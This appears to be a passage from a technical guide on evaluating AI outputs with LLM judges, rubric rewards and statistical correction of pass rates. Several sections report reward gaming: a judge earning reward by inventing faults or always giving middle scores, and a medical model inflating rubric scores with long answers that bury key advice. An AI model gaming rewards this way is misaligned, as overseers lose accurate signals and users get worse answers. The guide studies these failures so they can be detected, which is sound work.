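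The labels were also noisy. Claude Opus 5 re-examined 60 steps labelled incorrect, drawn from the two most common classes of error, and judged 26 of them sound without seeing the labels. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues think most of these were good steps whose Lean version had failed for formal reasons. A judge trained on such labels will learn to fail some sound steps, and part of its good result on the held-out proofs may come from learning the quirks of the labelling.

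### Checking the reasons behind a verdict

A judge can also reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, had mathematicians score proofs as 1 (complete), 0.5 (minor errors) or 0 (fatally flawed). They then trained a judge to list the faults in a proof and give it a score. The reward for the score was:

score reward = 1 − |judge's score − expert's score|

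This gives partial credit for near misses, so a judge can do fairly well by always giving the middle score. If the three scores were equally common, a judge that always answered 0.5 would average a reward of 0.67, while one that always answered 1 would average 0.50. A judge could also earn the full reward on a flawed proof by giving the right score, even if it invented the faults.

To prevent this, the researchers trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to check whether the reported faults exist and justify the score. Its rating multiplies the judge's reward, so a correct score with invented faults earns little. The average quality of the judge's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores were as accurate as before. However, the same meta-verifier measured this improvement, and the judge had been trained to get high ratings from it.

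The judge's performance as a filter is better evidence. Shao and colleagues used it to train a model to write proofs, then searched for proofs that passed 64 separate checks. Experts gave the best proofs for the 2024 Putnam competition 118 points out of 120.

In the last two rounds of training, the judge and meta-verifier also replaced the human labellers. A proof got the top label if repeated checks found no genuine fault. Quality checks showed that the labels agreed well with experts' judgements, but if the judge always overlooks a certain kind of error, proofs with that error will enter the training data as good examples.

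*AdvancedMathBench* shows how often judges reject bad proofs for the wrong reasons. When a rejection counted only if its reasons matched the experts' analysis, the average specificity of 11 models fell by 12.3 points, and that of GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting fell from 73.3% to 55.1%. The researchers also trained a judge, using a similar reward for sound reasons. Most of their roughly 2,000 expert-labelled proofs were bad, which could have taught the judge to reject too much, so they added about 1,200 good proofs made by repairing flawed ones. The final system, which accepts a proof only if it passes all eight separate checks, beat GPT-5.5 on held-out proofs.

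### How long a trained judge lasts

A judge trained on the mistakes of today's models may soon have to grade newer models. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, trained judges on answers to olympiad-style maths problems. The answers came from either older models, which solved 17–26% of the problems, or newer ones, which solved 42–50%. Each judge saw a right and a wrong answer from the same model, in both orders, and had to pick the right one both times. Combining three base models with three training methods gave nine judges for each set of answers.

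Most of the judges did best on the kind of answer they had trained on. All nine judges trained on the older models' answers did worse on the newer ones, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points. Eight of the nine trained on newer answers did better on those than on the older ones, so the newer answers were not simply harder to judge. Training on the newer answers instead of the older ones raised accuracy on the newer answers by 0.3 to 7.6 points.

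Judges trained on newer models' answers did about as well on older models' answers as the judges they would replace, scoring between 3.3 points lower and 2.1 points higher. Continuing to train an existing judge on newer answers also worked fairly well, bringing it within 0 to 3.3 points of a judge trained only on those answers.

New questions caused larger drops than new models. In 17 of 18 comparisons, judges did worse on questions they had not seen in training, by as much as 10.2 points, even though all the answers were new to them. A test that reuses training questions will therefore overstate how well the judge performs on new ones.

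These were pairwise judges built on small models from 2024 and early 2025, so the exact numbers may not apply to a current pointwise judge. But Li found that judges passed more of the failed patches from stronger coding agents, which suggests that pointwise judges have a similar problem. An operator should expect to retest a trained judge, and perhaps retrain it, whenever the graded system changes.

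### Rewarding rubrics that separate answers

Training a rubric writer is harder because rubrics usually aren't labelled as good or bad. A criterion that every answer passes provides no training signal, so one obvious idea is to reward criteria that some answers pass and others fail.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *GenRubric*, did this as part of a larger reward. Their rubric writer produces eight rubrics for each question. A fixed model writes one answer to suit each rubric, then grades every answer with every rubric. The reward has four parts:

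- Comprehensiveness, the average score that a rubric's answer gets from all the rubrics.
- The standard deviation of the total scores that the rubric gives to the answers.
- The standard deviation of each criterion's pass/fail verdicts.
- A penalty for criteria in the same rubric that give identical verdicts on every answer.

Comprehensiveness has a weight of 1 and the others have a weight of 0.1. The researchers tested the rubrics on 700 questions for which experts had written their own rubrics. The table shows how closely rubrics from a writer with 8 billion parameters agreed with the experts' rubrics when ranking eight models' answers.

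| Reward | Rank correlation with expert rubrics |
|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 0.324 |
| Comprehensiveness only | 0.438 |
| Plus spread of total scores | 0.444 |
| Plus spread of each criterion's verdicts | 0.443 |
| Plus penalty for identical criteria (full reward) | 0.452 |
| Full reward, weight on total-score spread raised to 0.3 | 0.417 |
| Full reward, weight on criterion spread raised to 0.5 | 0.409 |

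Most of the gain came from comprehensiveness. The two rewards for spread added a combined 0.005, which could easily be chance, and giving either of them more weight made the rubrics worse than leaving both out. The penalty for identical criteria may also remove important requirements. If every answer meets two unrelated requirements, the penalty treats them as duplicates because their verdicts are identical.

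*EvoRubric* (Guan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) trains one model to write both answers and rubrics. For each question, the model writes eight answers and four sets of new criteria to add to a fixed base rubric. The reward for a set of criteria combines three measures. The first comes from a frozen copy of the original model, which checks each criterion for factual errors and unsupported requirements. The second is the share of criteria that separate the answers at all. The third is how well the set's scores correlate with those from the other sets. The system stores up to ten new criteria for each question and drops a criterion once all the answers satisfy it.

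The next table shows how well the model answered medical questions after training with parts of this system removed.

| Version | HealthBench | LLMEval-Med |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 34.2 | 49.3 |
| Trained with fixed rubrics | 38.9 | 53.0 |
| Full EvoRubric | 45.1 | 53.8 |
| Without the reward for separating answers | 38.9 | 51.1 |
| Without agreement between sets | 40.8 | 50.2 |
| Without the validity check | 43.1 | 47.8 |

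Without the reward for separation, the HealthBench score was no better than with fixed rubrics. Removing the validity check left the model worse on the other benchmark than it had been before training. When people inspected the stored criteria for 20 medical questions, they found 39% invalid without the check and 5% with it.

The two studies are compatible because they measured different things. Chen and colleagues found that spread in the scores hardly helped a rubric rank answers as an expert's rubric would. Guan and colleagues measured how much a model learns from the rubrics, which requires rewards that differ between answers.

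### Difficulty and discrimination

Item response theory, which test designers use to analyse exam questions, offers a better measure of discrimination than spread. Yazdani and colleagues applied it to rubrics with this formula:

P(pass) = F(a × (z − b))

Here z is the quality of the answer, b is the difficulty of the criterion and a is its discrimination. F is the cumulative normal curve, which rises from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at zero. An answer whose quality equals the criterion's difficulty therefore has a 50% chance of passing.

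Suppose two criteria both have a difficulty of 1, and two answers have qualities of 0.5 and 1.5. The first criterion has an a of 2 and passes the weaker answer 16% of the time and the stronger one 84%. The second has an a of 0.2, and its figures are 46% and 54%. Both criteria pass about half of the answers, so their verdicts have about the same spread, but only the first criterion's verdicts depend strongly on quality.

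A small network predicts a and b from the wording of the question and the criterion. For each answer, the method then finds the z that best explains all its verdicts and uses this as the reward. The network keeps updating as the model improves. (Because z is not a simple sum, a criterion that every answer passes can still affect the differences between rewards.)

The gains were modest. Training a model with 4 billion parameters on these rewards raised the average share of criteria met by 1.7 points more than training it on a simple sum of points. For two other models, the differences were −0.2 and +0.1. All three results come from single training runs. Estimating a separate discrimination for each criterion barely improved predictions of held-out verdicts, scoring 79.5 compared with 79.4 when all criteria had the same value, where chance is 50.

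More practically, the formula can reduce requests to the judge, because it also shows which criteria will be most informative for the current answers. Training with only the most informative half came within 0.1 points of ordinary training with the full rubric, while making about half as many requests.

The method assumes that all the criteria measure one underlying quality. If most of them reward length, long answers get a high z. In a test where the judge was more lenient towards longer answers, the plain share of criteria met held up slightly better than z did.

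### Why spread is not the same as discrimination

For pass/fail verdicts, the standard deviation depends only on the share of answers that pass, p:

standard deviation = √(p × (1 − p))

The standard deviation of the verdicts is 0 when every answer gets the same verdict and reaches its maximum, 0.50, when half pass. Suppose seven of eight medical answers give a safe dose and one gives a dangerous dose. A criterion that fails only the dangerous answer has a standard deviation of 0.33. A criterion so vague that the judge decides at random averages about 0.46, so it would score higher if the reward measured only spread. So would an irrelevant criterion, such as "uses more than 300 words", if half the answers were that long.

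This objection rules out spread as the only reward, but neither GenRubric nor EvoRubric uses it that way. GenRubric gives spread a low weight, so a random criterion gains at most 0.05 from its own spread, and results got worse at higher weights. EvoRubric gives credit for any separation, so an even split earns no more than a seven-to-one split. It also rewards agreement with another rubric's scores, which random verdicts will not achieve consistently, and its validity check can reject an irrelevant criterion. An irrelevant preference that several rubrics share, such as one for long answers, could still get through if the checking model has it too.

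An operator who has known good and bad answers to the same question can reward each criterion by its own J instead of by spread, counting an answer that meets the criterion as a pass. Random criteria then earn about 0 on average, as do irrelevant ones if the feature they check for is equally common in good and bad answers. But a requirement that all the current answers meet still earns no reward.

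### Requirements that every good answer meets

Liu and Wang (2026), in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, argue that a rubric should describe the task, whether or not it separates the answers being compared. Their system, ReVeR, writes its criteria from the instruction alone and keeps requirements that every acceptable answer must meet, even if those answers don't differ on them. Some criteria are hard rules, and others are principles that an answer can meet to a degree. Meeting more hard rules always outweighs a better score on the principles.

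They first trained their rubric writer to imitate a stronger model. In a second stage, they rewarded it whenever its rubric gave the better of two labelled answers a higher score. The table compares the rubrics before and after the second stage.

| | Chat, before | Chat, after | Following instructions, before | Following instructions, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match with expert criteria (F1) | 32.1 | 27.0 | 46.3 | 38.1 |
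| Share of criteria that are hard rules | 48.2% | 37.8% | 66.1% | 52.5% |
| Picks the preferred answer | 52.7% | 52.3% | 61.0% | 62.1% |

The rubrics moved away from the experts' criteria, but they picked the preferred answer about as accurately as before. They tended to lose explicit requirements, such as writing entirely in Spanish, and gain vague ones, such as accuracy. Liu and Wang attribute this to ties earning no reward, since graded principles break ties that pass/fail rules leave in place.

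This is good evidence that rewarding discrimination can distort a rubric even when the labels are sound, but weaker evidence that the distortion does harm. Across 11 tests, average accuracy at picking the preferred answer rose from 68.1% to 69.1%. Models trained with the altered rubrics did slightly better under one training method and slightly worse under another. ReVeR also selected for discrimination to some extent, since its first stage discarded any rubric that scored the two labelled answers equally.

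Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, also write rubrics before any answers exist, but they ask for criteria that will distinguish between broadly acceptable answers. They use short programs to check fixed requirements, such as a word limit.

An operator can likewise keep two lists, one of essential requirements that stay in the rubric permanently and one of criteria that change as the model improves. Essential requirements that every answer currently meets need only occasional checks, which avoids most of the checking work and would still reveal if the model stopped meeting them.

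### Higher scores, worse answers

Criteria that distinguish between answers can still make a model worse if the reward simply adds up points. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes training a small model, Qwen3-4B, on medical questions with such a reward. The model's rubric score rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its appropriateness score on doctor-written criteria held out of training fell from 54.1 to 26.0.

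The trained model wrote answers four times as long. In reply to "My baby has a fever", it produced more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria, one of which was that the advice to seek care should not be buried in text. To find out what the reward favoured, the researchers edited the untrained model's answers. Mentioning a relevant item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. The model could therefore leave out important advice and make up the lost reward by adding such mentions.

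They then changed how the criteria combined:

| Reward | Rubric score | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Sum of points | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Sum of points, with half the length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria, in groups that must all hold | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Rewritten groups, each with a condition for failure | 35.0 | 36.8 |

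Shorter answers barely helped, but combining the same criteria differently recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness. No version came close to the untrained model's score. The size of the drop is uncertain because a language model did the scoring, but two judges that saw no rubric also preferred the untrained model's medical answers, in 66% and 94% of comparisons. With the same kind of reward, appropriateness fell less in science and dialogue than in medicine, and it rose in writing.

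Strict grouping can also leave the model with less to learn from. When the researchers merged all the groups into one, every answer received the same reward in about two thirds of the sets of answers, so the model learned nothing from those sets. A reward with compulsory requirements therefore also needs finer distinctions among the answers that meet them, or among those that do not.

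## Correcting reported pass rates for a judge's errors

Even a well-trained judge makes errors that distort the pass rates it reports. An operator who has measured the judge's sensitivity and specificity can use the reported pass rate to estimate how much of the work is actually good. This corrects the overall rate but doesn't show which passes were wrong.

### The Rogan–Gladen estimate

The pass rate equals (1 − specificity) + J × base rate. Solving for the base rate gives:

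estimated base rate = (pass rate + specificity − 1) / J

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. Lee and colleagues recommend it for LLM judges.

Suppose the competent judge from earlier and a weak judge each pass 80% of the answers they grade. The weak judge resembles many of those that checked feedback on student programs.

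| | Competent judge | Weak judge |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Specificity | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| J | 0.70 | 0.21 |
| Estimated base rate | 86% | 24% |
| Estimate if specificity is 0.05 lower | 85% | 0% |
| Estimate if specificity is 0.05 higher | 87% | 38% |

The competent judge's estimate changes little, while the weak judge's ranges from 0% to 38%. Even with 100 bad examples, the 95% margin of error on a specificity of 0.25 is about 0.08, so the operator cannot rule out any figure in that range.

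The weak judge passes 75% of bad answers and 96% of good ones, so its pass rate must fall between 75% and 96% however good the answers are. An error of one point in that pass rate therefore moves the corrected estimate by almost five points. If a judge passes good and bad answers at the same rate, J is 0 and the correction is impossible because the formula divides by zero.

The competent judge's estimate does depend on its sensitivity, because most of the answers are good. If the true sensitivity were 0.85 instead of 0.90, the estimate would rise to 92%, and at 0.95 it would fall to 80%.

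The formula can also give impossible results. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) applied it to a film catalogue for which specificity was estimated from only three labelled examples, and three of the four corrected rates were negative. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) sets negative estimates to zero. That is reasonable when the estimate is slightly negative, but a clearly negative one suggests that the error rates are wrong or don't apply to this batch, so the report should mention it.

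### How uncertain the corrected figure is

Lee and colleagues give the variance of the estimate, writing b for the estimated base rate:

variance = [pass rate × (1 − pass rate) / answers judged + (1 − b)² × specificity × (1 − specificity) / bad examples + b² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) / good examples] / J²

The three terms in the square brackets are the uncertainties in the pass rate, specificity and sensitivity. Dividing by J² magnifies all three by a factor of about 2 for the competent judge and 23 for the weak one. The next table applies the formula to 1,000 judged answers and a labelled set of 100 good and 100 bad examples.

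| | Competent judge | Weak judge |
|---|---|---|
| Variance due to the pass rate | 19% | 13% |
| Variance due to specificity | 4% | 86% |
| Variance due to sensitivity | 77% | 2% |
| Estimate and 95% interval | 86% (78–94%) | 24% (0–57%) |

Judging more answers reduces only the first term. Even an unlimited number would shrink the competent judge's margin only from 8.2 points to 7.4, so an operator who wants a narrower interval usually needs more labels.

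For small labelled sets, Lee and colleagues add one correct and one incorrect verdict to each group of examples before calculating the interval, so that a perfect score on a few examples doesn't count as certainty.

They say that about 200 labelled examples are enough for an interval narrower than 0.1 when the judge has a sensitivity of 0.9, a specificity of 0.7 and a pass rate of 30%. This seems too optimistic, because their formula gives a 95% interval about 0.13 wide for 100 good and 100 bad examples, and getting below 0.1 takes roughly 360 examples. This case is also favourable, because the estimated base rate is exactly zero and the half of the interval below zero is cut off. At a pass rate of 50%, 200 examples would give an interval about 0.21 wide.

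### Dividing the labels between good and bad examples

An even split is a good choice for measuring J, but not necessarily for correcting a pass rate. When both error rates are small, Lee and colleagues show that the shortest interval comes from roughly this ratio:

bad examples / good examples = (1 / pass rate − 1) × √[(1 − specificity) / (1 − sensitivity)]

For the competent judge at a pass rate of 80%, the ratio is 0.25 × √2, or 0.35. Splitting 200 labels in that ratio gives 148 good examples and 52 bad ones, which reduces the margin from 8.2 points to 7.2. Since the operator doesn't know the error rates in advance, Lee and colleagues suggest starting with about ten examples of each kind and using those to plan the rest.

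The rule fails for a judge that misses most bad work. It would give the weak judge 104 bad examples and 96 good ones, whereas minimising the variance directly gives about 175 bad and 25 good. Trying a few splits in the full formula is safer.

### When labels alone do better

The operator could instead skip the judge, have people read a random sample of the system's answers, and report the share that are good. With 200 answers and a base rate of 86%, the margin would be 4.8 points, much smaller than the 8.2 points from using 200 labels to correct the competent judge.

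Lee and colleagues calculated how accurate a judge must be to be worth using, assuming it can grade an unlimited number of answers. If its sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed 0.854, and at that level the judge helps only when about half of the answers are good. The requirement gets stricter as the share of good answers rises above half. By their formula, both rates must be at least 0.93 when 90% of answers are good, and about 0.98 when 98% are good.

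They tested seven judges on data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers, and none met the condition. Claude Opus 4.6 was among the closest. On AlpacaEval, a benchmark of human preferences, even the small GPT-4.1-mini met it. Whether the condition holds therefore depends on the task as well as the judge.

Correction can also make a ranking worse. Lee and colleagues ranked six models on Chatbot Arena, using 100 random splits of the data with 10% of the labels set aside for calibration. With Gemini 3 Flash as the judge, correction raised the share of splits that ranked all six models correctly from 0% to 37%. But with GPT-4.1, it cut that share from 86% to 46%, because the error rates were too uncertain. With 40% of the labels set aside, correction helped GPT-4.1 too, raising the share from 61% to 75%.

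The case for Rogan–Gladen is strongest when labels are easy to get or reusable, as with planted errors. But if planted errors are easier to spot than real ones, the correction will be wrong. If the competent judge really caught only 50% of the system's bad answers, a pass rate of 80% would mean that 75% of the answers were good, not 86%.

### Prediction-powered inference

When the labels come from a random sample of the system's answers, prediction-powered inference makes better use of them. It starts with the share of good answers in the sample and uses the judge only to adjust that figure. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, developed the version that most of the later work on judges uses. For a pass/fail judge, the formula is:

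estimate = share of labelled answers that are good + λ × (pass rate on unlabelled answers − pass rate on labelled answers)

Suppose experts read a random 200 of 1,200 answers and find 170 good. The judge passed 150 of those and 4 of the 30 bad ones, or 77% of the sample. It passed 80% of the other 1,000, so the sample was probably slightly worse than the rest. With λ at 0.45, the estimate is 0.85 + 0.45 × (0.80 − 0.77), or 86%.

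The weight λ controls how far the estimate relies on the judge. At 0 the method uses the labels alone, and at 1 it takes the judge's difference at face value. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give the value that minimises the variance:

λ = [unlabelled answers / all answers] × base rate × (1 − base rate) × J / [pass rate × (1 − pass rate)]

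A judge with a J of 0 gets a λ of 0, so it cannot make the estimate worse. The next table gives approximate 95% margins, in percentage points, for 200 labels and 1,000 other answers.

| Method | Competent judge | Weak judge |
|---|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen, 100 good and 100 bad examples | 8.2 | 33 |
| Labels alone, 200 random answers | 4.8 | 5.9 |
| PPI++, the same 200 random answers | 4.0 | 5.8 |

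The competent judge makes 200 labels worth about 290, while the weak judge adds almost nothing.

Chen and colleagues proved that, when the labelled answers are chosen at random and the judge is imperfect, even plain prediction-powered inference (λ = 1) has lower variance than Rogan–Gladen in large samples. Rogan–Gladen does not use the number of labelled answers that were good, which is useful information if the sample is random. In their simulations, Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as PPI++ intervals when the judge had a sensitivity and specificity of 0.6.

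They also tried both methods on three pairs of models from Chatbot Arena, using 10% of the 414–494 human votes in each comparison as labels. The 90% intervals from PPI++ had average widths of 0.27–0.30, while those from Rogan–Gladen averaged 0.76–0.96, the widest of which covers nearly every possible answer.

### What each method assumes

PPI++ assumes that the labelled answers are a random sample of the work being measured. Rogan–Gladen doesn't, but it assumes that the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity on the labelled set as on the new work.

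The difference matters because a labelled set often contains extra bad examples. Suppose half of the labelled answers are bad, and the competent judge passes 55% of the labelled set and 80% of the system's answers. PPI++ with a λ of 0.45 then gives 0.50 + 0.45 × (0.80 − 0.55), or 61%, while Rogan–Gladen gives the true figure of 86%.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that if the labels come from a different system, the only λ that removes the bias is 1/J. In the example, this gives 0.50 + 0.25 / 0.70, which is again 86%. With that λ, PPI++ becomes identical to Rogan–Gladen, including its instability when J is small. The advantage of PPI++ therefore comes from having labels from the system under test, which no choice of λ can replace.

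An operator can collect more labels where they are most useful by still choosing answers at random, but with unequal probabilities. For instance, people might label a random 50% of the answers the judge failed and 10% of those it passed. Each labelled answer that the judge failed then counts as two answers, and each that it passed counts as ten. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, recommend a random audit of this general kind as the default when human labellers are available.

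### Reusing one set of error rates for two systems

With Rogan–Gladen, an operator can measure a judge's error rates once and use them to correct the pass rate of every new system, provided the judge makes errors at the same rates on each one. The regression correction of Jain and colleagues relies on the same assumption. If the rates differ, correcting the pass rates can strengthen a false conclusion.

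With shared error rates, the correction simply undoes the shrinkage of the gap between two systems described earlier:

corrected gap = gap in pass rates / J

As long as J is positive, this correction never changes which system is ahead. If the raw pass rates are in the wrong order, the corrected ones will be too, with a larger gap between them.

In the earlier example, a judge passes 90% of the good answers from two systems, but 20% of system A's bad answers and 40% of system B's. If 80% of A's answers are good and 78% of B's, the pass rates are 76% and 79%. If the operator corrects both with the error rates measured on A, the estimates are 80% and 84%, so B appears four points better than A when it is two points worse.

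Fiedler gives a formula for the bias when a system is corrected with another system's error rates:

bias = [base rate × difference in sensitivity − (1 − base rate) × difference in specificity] / J

Here the base rate is for the system being corrected, J is for the other system, and each difference is the first system's rate minus the other's. For system B, the bias is [0.78 × 0 − 0.22 × (−0.20)] / 0.70, or 6.3 points.

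Fiedler simulated comparisons between two systems whose true gap was five points. In one set, the judge's J differed by 0.05 between the systems. The intervals from shared error rates missed the true gap too often even at moderate values of J, and more often as J fell. In the other set, J was 0.3 for one system and up to 0.6 for the other. When the difference in J was largest, the shared correction was more biased than the raw pass rates, and its intervals contained the true gap less often. Throughout, the intervals from PPI++ with labels from each system contained the true gap about as often as their stated coverage.

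### The MMLU-Pro comparison

Fiedler then tested the methods on real questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark with known answers. Two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, graded two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The judges read each model's reasoning with the final answer removed and decided whether it led to the correct answer. Fiedler used a third of the questions as labelled examples and the rest as the test.

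| Subject and judge | J on Gemma 3 | J on Qwen 2.5 | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 | −0.12 (−0.25 to 0.02) |
| Maths, Gemma 4 | 0.64 | 0.67 | −0.03 (−0.14 to 0.08) |
| Biology, Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 | −0.29 (−0.46 to −0.13) |
| Biology, Gemma 4 | 0.18 | 0.53 | −0.35 (−0.51 to −0.19) |

The next table gives the estimated lead of Gemma 3 over Qwen 2.5 in percentage points, with 95% intervals for the corrected figures. The shared correction applied Qwen's error rates to both models. PPI++ used the same total number of labels, split between the models, and the separate correction used twice as many.

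| Subject and judge | True lead | Raw | Shared error rates | Separate error rates | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, Mistral Large | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −3.7 (−17.6 to 8.1) | −0.9 (−8.4 to 5.9) |
| Maths, Gemma 4 | +0.3 | −3.8 | −5.7 (−10.6 to −1.0) | −0.8 (−8.6 to 7.2) | −0.8 (−8.3 to 6.0) |
| Biology, Mistral Large | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −0.2 (−63.5 to 52.8) | +14.9 (5.9 to 23.7) |
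| Biology, Gemma 4 | +4.8 | −11.5 | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) | −6.6 (−64.1 to 34.6) | +13.7 (4.2 to 22.4) |

In biology, Gemma 3 outscored Qwen by almost five points, yet the shared correction put it 22–33 points behind, with intervals that clearly ruled out a lead. The judge, Mistral Large, had passed 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma 3's. Applying Qwen's error rates to Gemma 3's 70% pass rate gave an estimated accuracy of 24%, while its true accuracy was 77%.

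Using separate error rates removed the false confidence but made the intervals too wide to be useful. PPI++ got the direction right but exaggerated the lead. When J is this low, PPI++ relies mostly on the labelled questions, and Gemma 3 may have done unusually well on those. Doubling the labels barely changed the estimate.

The maths results are more worrying in one way, because the differences in J gave no clear warning. The intervals for both differences included zero, yet the shared correction wrongly put Gemma 3 behind with apparent confidence. Fiedler therefore uses J and the difference in J to flag possible problems, not to show that a comparison is sound.

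Sensitivity and specificity are worth comparing separately, as well as J, because a judge can have the same J on two systems but different error rates. Suppose its sensitivity is 0.90 and its specificity 0.80 on one system, and the reverse on another. J is 0.70 for both, but correcting the second system's pass rate with the first system's error rates would make it 14 points too low. In the maths comparison, Mistral Large's sensitivity was six points lower on Gemma 3 (interval 2 to 10 points), although the interval for the difference in J included zero.

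The gap between two models' raw scores can also be right by accident. On law questions, Mistral Large passed 72% of Gemma 3's answers and 70% of Qwen's, when the true accuracies were 33% and 31%. The gap was almost exactly right, but both scores were about 39 points too high.

The two models are small and have similar accuracy, and the judges never saw the final answers. Better judges and larger gaps between systems would cause fewer reversals.

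### New versions and different kinds of work

Li found the same problem when comparing new versions of coding agents with old ones. Correcting the new version's pass rate with the judge's error rates on the old version raised the error in the comparison from 3.8 to 19.5 points. The correction stops the judge's errors from shrinking the gap between versions, but it also magnifies any change in the judge's behaviour by dividing it by J. Successive versions are often close in quality, so the correction can easily add more error than it removes.

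Ameur and colleagues point out that a judge's errors may depend on what an agent does, even if the judge never learns which agent it is grading. They cite an analysis of web agents in which three judges' sensitivity was 0.84–0.88 on the shortest third of runs and 0.18–0.48 on the longest third. Applying the same correction to every agent would therefore give too low a score to an agent that takes more steps.

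In their partly simulated test with four agents, the shared correction was off by up to 24.5 points and never ranked the agents correctly in 250 attempts. A random audit of each agent's work kept the average error below 0.3 points. Measuring error rates separately for each kind of run would also work in principle, but it takes many labels. With 48 kinds of run and 4,800 labels, the typical error was still 7.7 points, compared with about 2 points when people audited a random 12% of the work.

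Labels from each system remove the bias, but they may not show which of two close systems is better. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026), correcting two conditions separately reduced the difference between them from 11.3 points to 3.2, with an interval from −14.6 to 19.7. Using the judge may also save very little labelling in such comparisons. When Li had the results from both versions of an agent labelled on the same 80 tasks, adding the judge's verdicts narrowed the interval by only 5%. Two versions of an agent mostly solve the same tasks, so there are few real differences for the judge to detect.

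### What to report

A report of a judge-based score should let readers check the correction or redo it. Fiedler's checklist covers most of what they need, and the problems above add a few items:

- The raw pass rate, the number of answers judged and the exact version of the judge.
- The corrected estimate and the method behind it.
- How many good and bad examples people labelled, which system produced them, and whether they were a random sample.
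- Sensitivity, specificity and J for each graded system, with intervals.
- For a comparison, the differences in all three between the systems, and whether the systems did the same tasks.
- An interval for the final figure, and which sources of uncertainty it includes.
- Whether anyone checked the results along the way and could have stopped early.

The last item matters because an ordinary 95% interval is valid only if it is checked once. Ameur and colleagues simulated 200 audits of up to 3,000 answers, recalculating the interval after every answer. Ordinary intervals contained the true value at every check in 53.5% of the audits, compared with 99.5% for wider intervals designed for continuous checking.

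For the 1,200 answers in the PPI++ example, a short report might read: "The judge passed 80% of 1,000 answers. Experts labelled another 200, chosen at random from the same system, and found 170 good. On those 200, the judge's sensitivity was 0.88, its specificity 0.87 and its J 0.75 (0.62–0.88). Combining the labels and verdicts with PPI++, we estimate that 86% of the system's answers are good (82–90%). The interval accounts for uncertainty from which answers were sampled and labelled, but not for disagreement between experts."

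If J is low or differs between systems, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim instead of picking the method with the most favourable result. For the biology questions, that would mean reporting that the judges could not show which model was better.

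## Testing whether a pass predicts later outcomes

A corrected pass rate estimates how much of a system's work experts would call good, but not how much of it later succeeds. Experts may approve a code change that breaks something a week later, or a web page that sells less than the one it replaced. An outcome test compares a judge's verdicts with what later happened to the work.

### Labels and outcomes

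A judge can agree with expert labels for poor reasons, because appearances also influence people. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, found that predictors using only the surface form of answers matched 55–67% of the labels in five public datasets, compared with about half for a coin flip between two answers.

Outcomes usually depend less on how the work looks, but quality is not the only thing that affects them:

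| Work | Outcome | What else can affect it |
|---|---|---|
| Code change | The project's maintainers merge it | Who submitted it |
| Code change | Somebody has to fix a bug in it | How actively people work on that code |
| New version of a web page | It wins an A/B test, which shows each version to random visitors | Chance, if there are few visitors |
| Scientific analysis | Other researchers reproduce the result | Flaws in the shared data |

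The first two rows have caused trouble in practice. In *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful*, Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues (2026) analysed 40,214 proposed code changes by people and AI agents. The submitter's attributes influenced merge decisions more than anything else, so a merge is an imperfect sign of quality.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) looked for bug fixes after AI-written changes at one company. Developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to make a bug fix within seven days of an AI-written change than of another change. But they were also 4.8 points more likely to add a new feature, which defects should not cause. A direct comparison of the two effects found a difference of 0.3 points, which could easily be chance, so the developers were probably just making more changes overall.

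### Running the test

An outcome test has six steps:

1. Choose the outcome and the follow-up period, such as a bug fix within 30 days.
2. Have the judge grade the work, and lock the verdicts before anyone knows the outcomes.
3. Use the work whatever the verdict, or at least use a random sample of what failed.
4. Hide the verdicts from anyone who can influence the outcome. A maintainer who knows that a change passed may merge it for that reason.
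5. At the end of the period, compare the outcomes of passed and failed work.
6. Make the same comparison for a simple rule that ignores the content of the work.

Testing on old work is quicker because the outcomes already exist, but those outcomes can influence the verdicts. The judge model's training data may include them, or the work itself may reveal them, as when a sales conversation ends with the customer paying.

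A short follow-up period misses failures that appear late, while a long one includes events unrelated to the work. The company study used both 7 and 14 days, and its conclusion was the same with either.

Suppose a company merges 400 code changes regardless of the judge's verdict and waits 30 days:

| | No defect found | Defect found | Share with a defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge passed | 270 | 30 | 10% |
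| Judge failed | 75 | 25 | 25% |

The difference is 15 points, give or take 9, so the verdicts carry information about later defects. Accuracy is misleading here, as it is with labels. The judge is correct on 74% of the changes and a rule that passes everything is correct on 86%, but the judge's J is 0.24 and the rule's is 0.

A tougher test is to compare the judge with a rule that uses only easily available facts, such as the length of a change. If failing the 100 longest changes would also have caught about 25 of the 55 defective ones, the company could use line counts instead of the judge.

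### When failed work has no outcome

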